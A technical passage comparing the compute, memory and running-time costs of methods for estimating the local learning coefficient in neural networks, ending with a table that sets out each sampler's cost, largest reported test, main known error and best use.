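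The minibatch chain makes 25 passes through the data, and a full-data chain of the same length makes 50,000, which is 2,000 times as many. Computing the gradient for one example in a dense network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter. At a hundred million parameters, an accelerator that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the minibatch chain in 2.5 minutes and the full-data chain in 3.5 days. A single full-data reference chain would therefore be feasible, although Furman and Lau's description of full-gradient methods as too slow at this size is fair for a benchmark of a hundred networks.

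The random-direction method takes little compute mainly because Scherlis and Belrose use small evaluation sets, such as the 1,024 images in the table. Each step of the search halves the uncertainty in the radius, so 25 steps fix the log volume along one direction to within about 1, even with 31 million parameters. On all million examples, the same search would take 2.5 billion loss evaluations, 100 times the number of gradients in the minibatch chain. However, the small set makes the estimate less accurate, because a direction that affects only the omitted examples looks flat.

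The nested-sampling figure assumes 100 live points and 100 moves per replacement. The compute nested sampling needs grows roughly as λ², because both the number of replacements and the number of moves grow with λ.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

Most of a chain's steps are used to reach the right region. The benchmark discards 90% of them. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, discard 95% in one of their two experiments. They use the same kind of RMSProp-SGLD chain as LLC estimates, but to estimate susceptibilities, which measure how a network's sampled losses respond to a change in the data.

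Averaging over draws matters much less when λ is large. In the 20-layer linear network with λ = 91,602.5, the scaled excess loss of one independent draw has a standard deviation of √λ, which is 0.33% of λ. One good draw would be enough if its loss were computed on the full dataset. This would take two passes through the data, one for the draw's loss and one for the anchor's.

Each additional chain repeats the burn-in. For a network of 14.8 million parameters, Hitchcock and colleagues ran 12 chains of 10,240 steps with batches of 256, which required 31 million example gradients in total. One long chain with the same number of retained draws would need about an eighth as many steps. But if a chain needs nearly 10,000 steps to settle, its slowest directions barely change over the next 512 steps, so separate chains provide more independent information than one long chain. They can also reveal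 a failure to converge.

These chains used nearly twice as many example gradients as the network's training run, which used 17 million. Each retained draw also required computing the loss on 4,096 evaluation examples, which added 25 million loss evaluations in total. In the second experiment, on a network of 433,000 parameters, sampling and training each used 4.1 million example gradients. Repeating either estimate at many checkpoints would therefore take far more computation than training the network did.

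Tracking the local learning coefficient during training can take much less compute when only the trend matters. Furman and Lau tracked it in deep linear networks using 100 steps with batches of 128 at each checkpoint, or 12,800 per-example gradients. The estimates rose when the training loss dropped, although such short chains are unlikely to give accurate absolute values.

Tuning requires additional compute. Hitchcock and colleagues swept the step size, nβ and γ over several checkpoints, inspected the loss traces and added more values until one combination worked at every checkpoint. Trying four values of each hyperparameter would take 64 runs per checkpoint. When no combination worked, they increased the number of steps or the batch size. They describe the robustness of this procedure as an open question.

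Some checks take more computation than the chain itself. Furman and Lau suggest computing the Metropolis acceptance probability on one step in twenty. With full-data gradients at both ends of the step, this would take 5 billion example gradients over the benchmark's chain, 200 times as many as the chain uses. Minibatch values take little computation but make the check noisy. Replica exchange also takes a lot of computation if swaps use full-data losses. With 20 chains, one round of swaps takes 20 million loss evaluations, so 25 rounds take as many loss evaluations as the minibatch chains take example gradients.

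Larger models need more steps as well as more arithmetic per step. With the step sizes and chain lengths that Furman and Lau chose, an unconstrained weight moved less than half as far in their largest linear networks as in their smallest. Moving as far in the largest networks would have taken 250,000 steps instead of 50,000. They suggest that a parameterization designed to carry tuned settings from small networks to large ones might reduce the problem.

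### Steps of unequal value

These formulas give the compute per step, but a user needs to know how much compute an estimate with a given error takes, which also depends on how fast the sampler explores. RMSProp scaling, for instance, can cut the relaxation time a hundredfold with almost the same compute per step.

Minibatch chains use 2,000 times fewer examples per step than full-data chains, but they save only a factor of about 14 in total computation when both are held to the same error in the steepest direction. This assumes that the model is well specified and has ordinary label noise. At the benchmark's settings, minibatch noise then adds about 145 times as much error as the finite step does. To keep the total error at 5%, a minibatch chain therefore needs steps 146 times smaller than a full-data chain without an acceptance test, and so 146 times as many of them.

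More generally, the factor is n/(m + nβ). For small batches this is close to 1/β, which is log n at the usual temperature. The formula has two practical consequences:

- The batch size hardly affects the total. Batches of 10,000 instead of 500 would take 13% more gradients but 18 times fewer steps, which suits parallel hardware.
- The cost of a minibatch estimate isn't independent of the dataset size. At β = 1/log n it grows as n/log n, because a narrower posterior tolerates less gradient noise.

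Work on language models avoids this growth by fixing nβ at a small value, such as 30 for Pythia-6.9B. The estimate then takes the same amount of compute however large the training set is, but it describes the loss at a coarser scale.

An acceptance test can further increase the compute needed for a full-data chain. With a million directions of equal curvature, MALA needs ηh ≈ 0.01 to accept 90% of its proposals, whereas an uncorrected chain with a 5% error can use ηh ≈ 0.19. Removing that error therefore takes 19 times as many steps. The extra steps are hard to justify for a large network whose localization strength may bias the estimate by much more than 5%. They are worthwhile for a small network because a corrected chain separates sampling errors from errors in the target.

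A fair comparison would plot error against the number of example gradients for every sampler, on networks with known coefficients and with the same β and γ. The count would include tuning and failed runs, and tuning would not use the true coefficients. The comparison would also need the exact mean-loss value for each target, since even a perfect sampler can give an estimate that differs from λ. The benchmark in *From Global to Local* meets some of these conditions. It runs five samplers for the same number of steps with the same batch size, so they use similar amounts of compute, but it uses the true coefficients to judge step sizes and tests only one chain length.

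Adding a full-data sampler to the benchmark would be practical for the smallest networks. At 10,000 parameters, 50 billion gradients take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, a fifth of what one minibatch chain takes at a hundred million parameters.

### Memory

Each minibatch sampler stores three vectors with one entry per parameter: the current parameters, the anchor and the gradient. In the pseudocode in *From Global to Local*, RMSProp-SGLD adds one vector for the squared gradients, AdamSGLD adds two, and SGHMC and SGNHT each add one for the velocity. SGNHT also stores its variable friction, which is a single number.

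For a model with 6.9 billion parameters in 32-bit precision, a vector with one entry per parameter takes 27.6 gigabytes. Plain SGLD needs 83 gigabytes, RMSProp-SGLD and the momentum samplers need 110, and AdamSGLD needs 138, not including the network's activations. Sampling a single attention head takes much less memory, because the sampler stores no velocity or running average for the frozen weights.

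A temperature ladder needs no extra memory if the chains run one after another. Replica exchange stores a copy of the parameters for every temperature, and nested sampling stores one for every live point. At this model size, each copy takes 28 gigabytes, so a hundred live points would take 2.8 terabytes.

### Running times and largest models

Few papers report running times. In their attention-head test, Hitchcock and Hoogland took about 15 minutes on one TPUv4, a Google accelerator, to compute each curve of LLC estimates over training. They used devinterp, a software package for LLC estimation, to run plain and RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD at four step sizes each. The eight curves took about two hours in total, twice as long as training the transformer. At that rate, computing one curve for each of the transformer's 32 heads would take eight hours.

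*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports using 16 to 40 Nvidia H200 GPUs at once to estimate susceptibilities for Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it does not give the total GPU-hours. For the smallest model, sampling used four chains of 100 draws, with 55 steps between draws and 16 sequences per batch, for a total of 352,000 sequence gradients.

The largest model with an LLC estimate is Pythia-6.9B, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. The work on the nine-billion-parameter reward model used RMSProp-SGLD for a purpose other than LLC estimation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes that LLCs have so far been tracked through training only in relatively small networks, with preliminary validation. Pythia-6.9B is much larger, but there is no exact LLC to compare its estimate against, so *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses the correlation with compressibility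 as an independent check.

More computation wouldn't necessarily improve such estimates. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the standard pull toward the anchor lets each weight in Pythia-1B move by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to prevent this, they sampled little more than the Gaussian around the anchor. A longer or more exact chain would sample either distribution more accurately, but it wouldn't solve either problem.

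One alternative was to confine the samples to a region where the model's predictions stay the same, and to compute the Fisher information for each of 144 components at 154 checkpoints. Once its eigenvalues (the curvatures h_i) are known, the sum Σ r_i/2 gives the quadratic part of the LLC estimate at every temperature, so a temperature ladder requires almost no extra computation. The non-quadratic part still requires samples.

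The sum of the eigenvalues may be enough to detect changes during training, and it takes even less computation. It needs only one gradient per example, with the label drawn from the model's own predictions. Ji and colleagues found that changes in this sum had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much removing a component altered the predictions. Much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the sum is less informative about individual components.

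In the table below, "chain" means the cost of one minibatch or full-data chain, whichever the user chooses.

| Method | Cost | Largest reported test | Main known error | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SGLD | Tm | 100 million parameters, known coefficients | Too low at very degenerate points | Baseline for less degenerate networks |
| RMSProp-SGLD | Tm, one extra vector | 9 billion parameters, not for an LLC | Too high at generic points | Large networks |
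| AdamSGLD | Tm, two extra vectors | 100 million parameters, known coefficients | Too high at generic points, with no clear warning of a bad step size | Cross-check on RMSProp-SGLD |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Tm, one extra vector | 100 million parameters, known coefficients | More sensitive to step size in large networks | Small networks |
| MALA, HMC and NUTS | Tn | About 20,000 parameters | Slow exploration where valleys cross | Reference values for small networks |
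| Variance estimator | Chain with 2λ + 6 times as many draws | Small MNIST networks | Minibatch noise raises it | Small λ and an unreliable anchor loss |
| Slope over temperatures | J × chain | Multilayer perceptrons and transformers | The pull lowers it | Large λ and an unreliable anchor loss |
| Thermodynamic integration | J × chain | Small statistical models | Gaps between temperatures | Absolute volume |
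| Random directions | k × search steps × examples | 31 million parameters | Volume far too small, slope near d/2 | Rough lower bound on volume |
| Nested sampling | Replacements × moves × n | 165 coordinates in physics, no LLC | Walks too short to give fresh draws | Full volume curve of a very small model |
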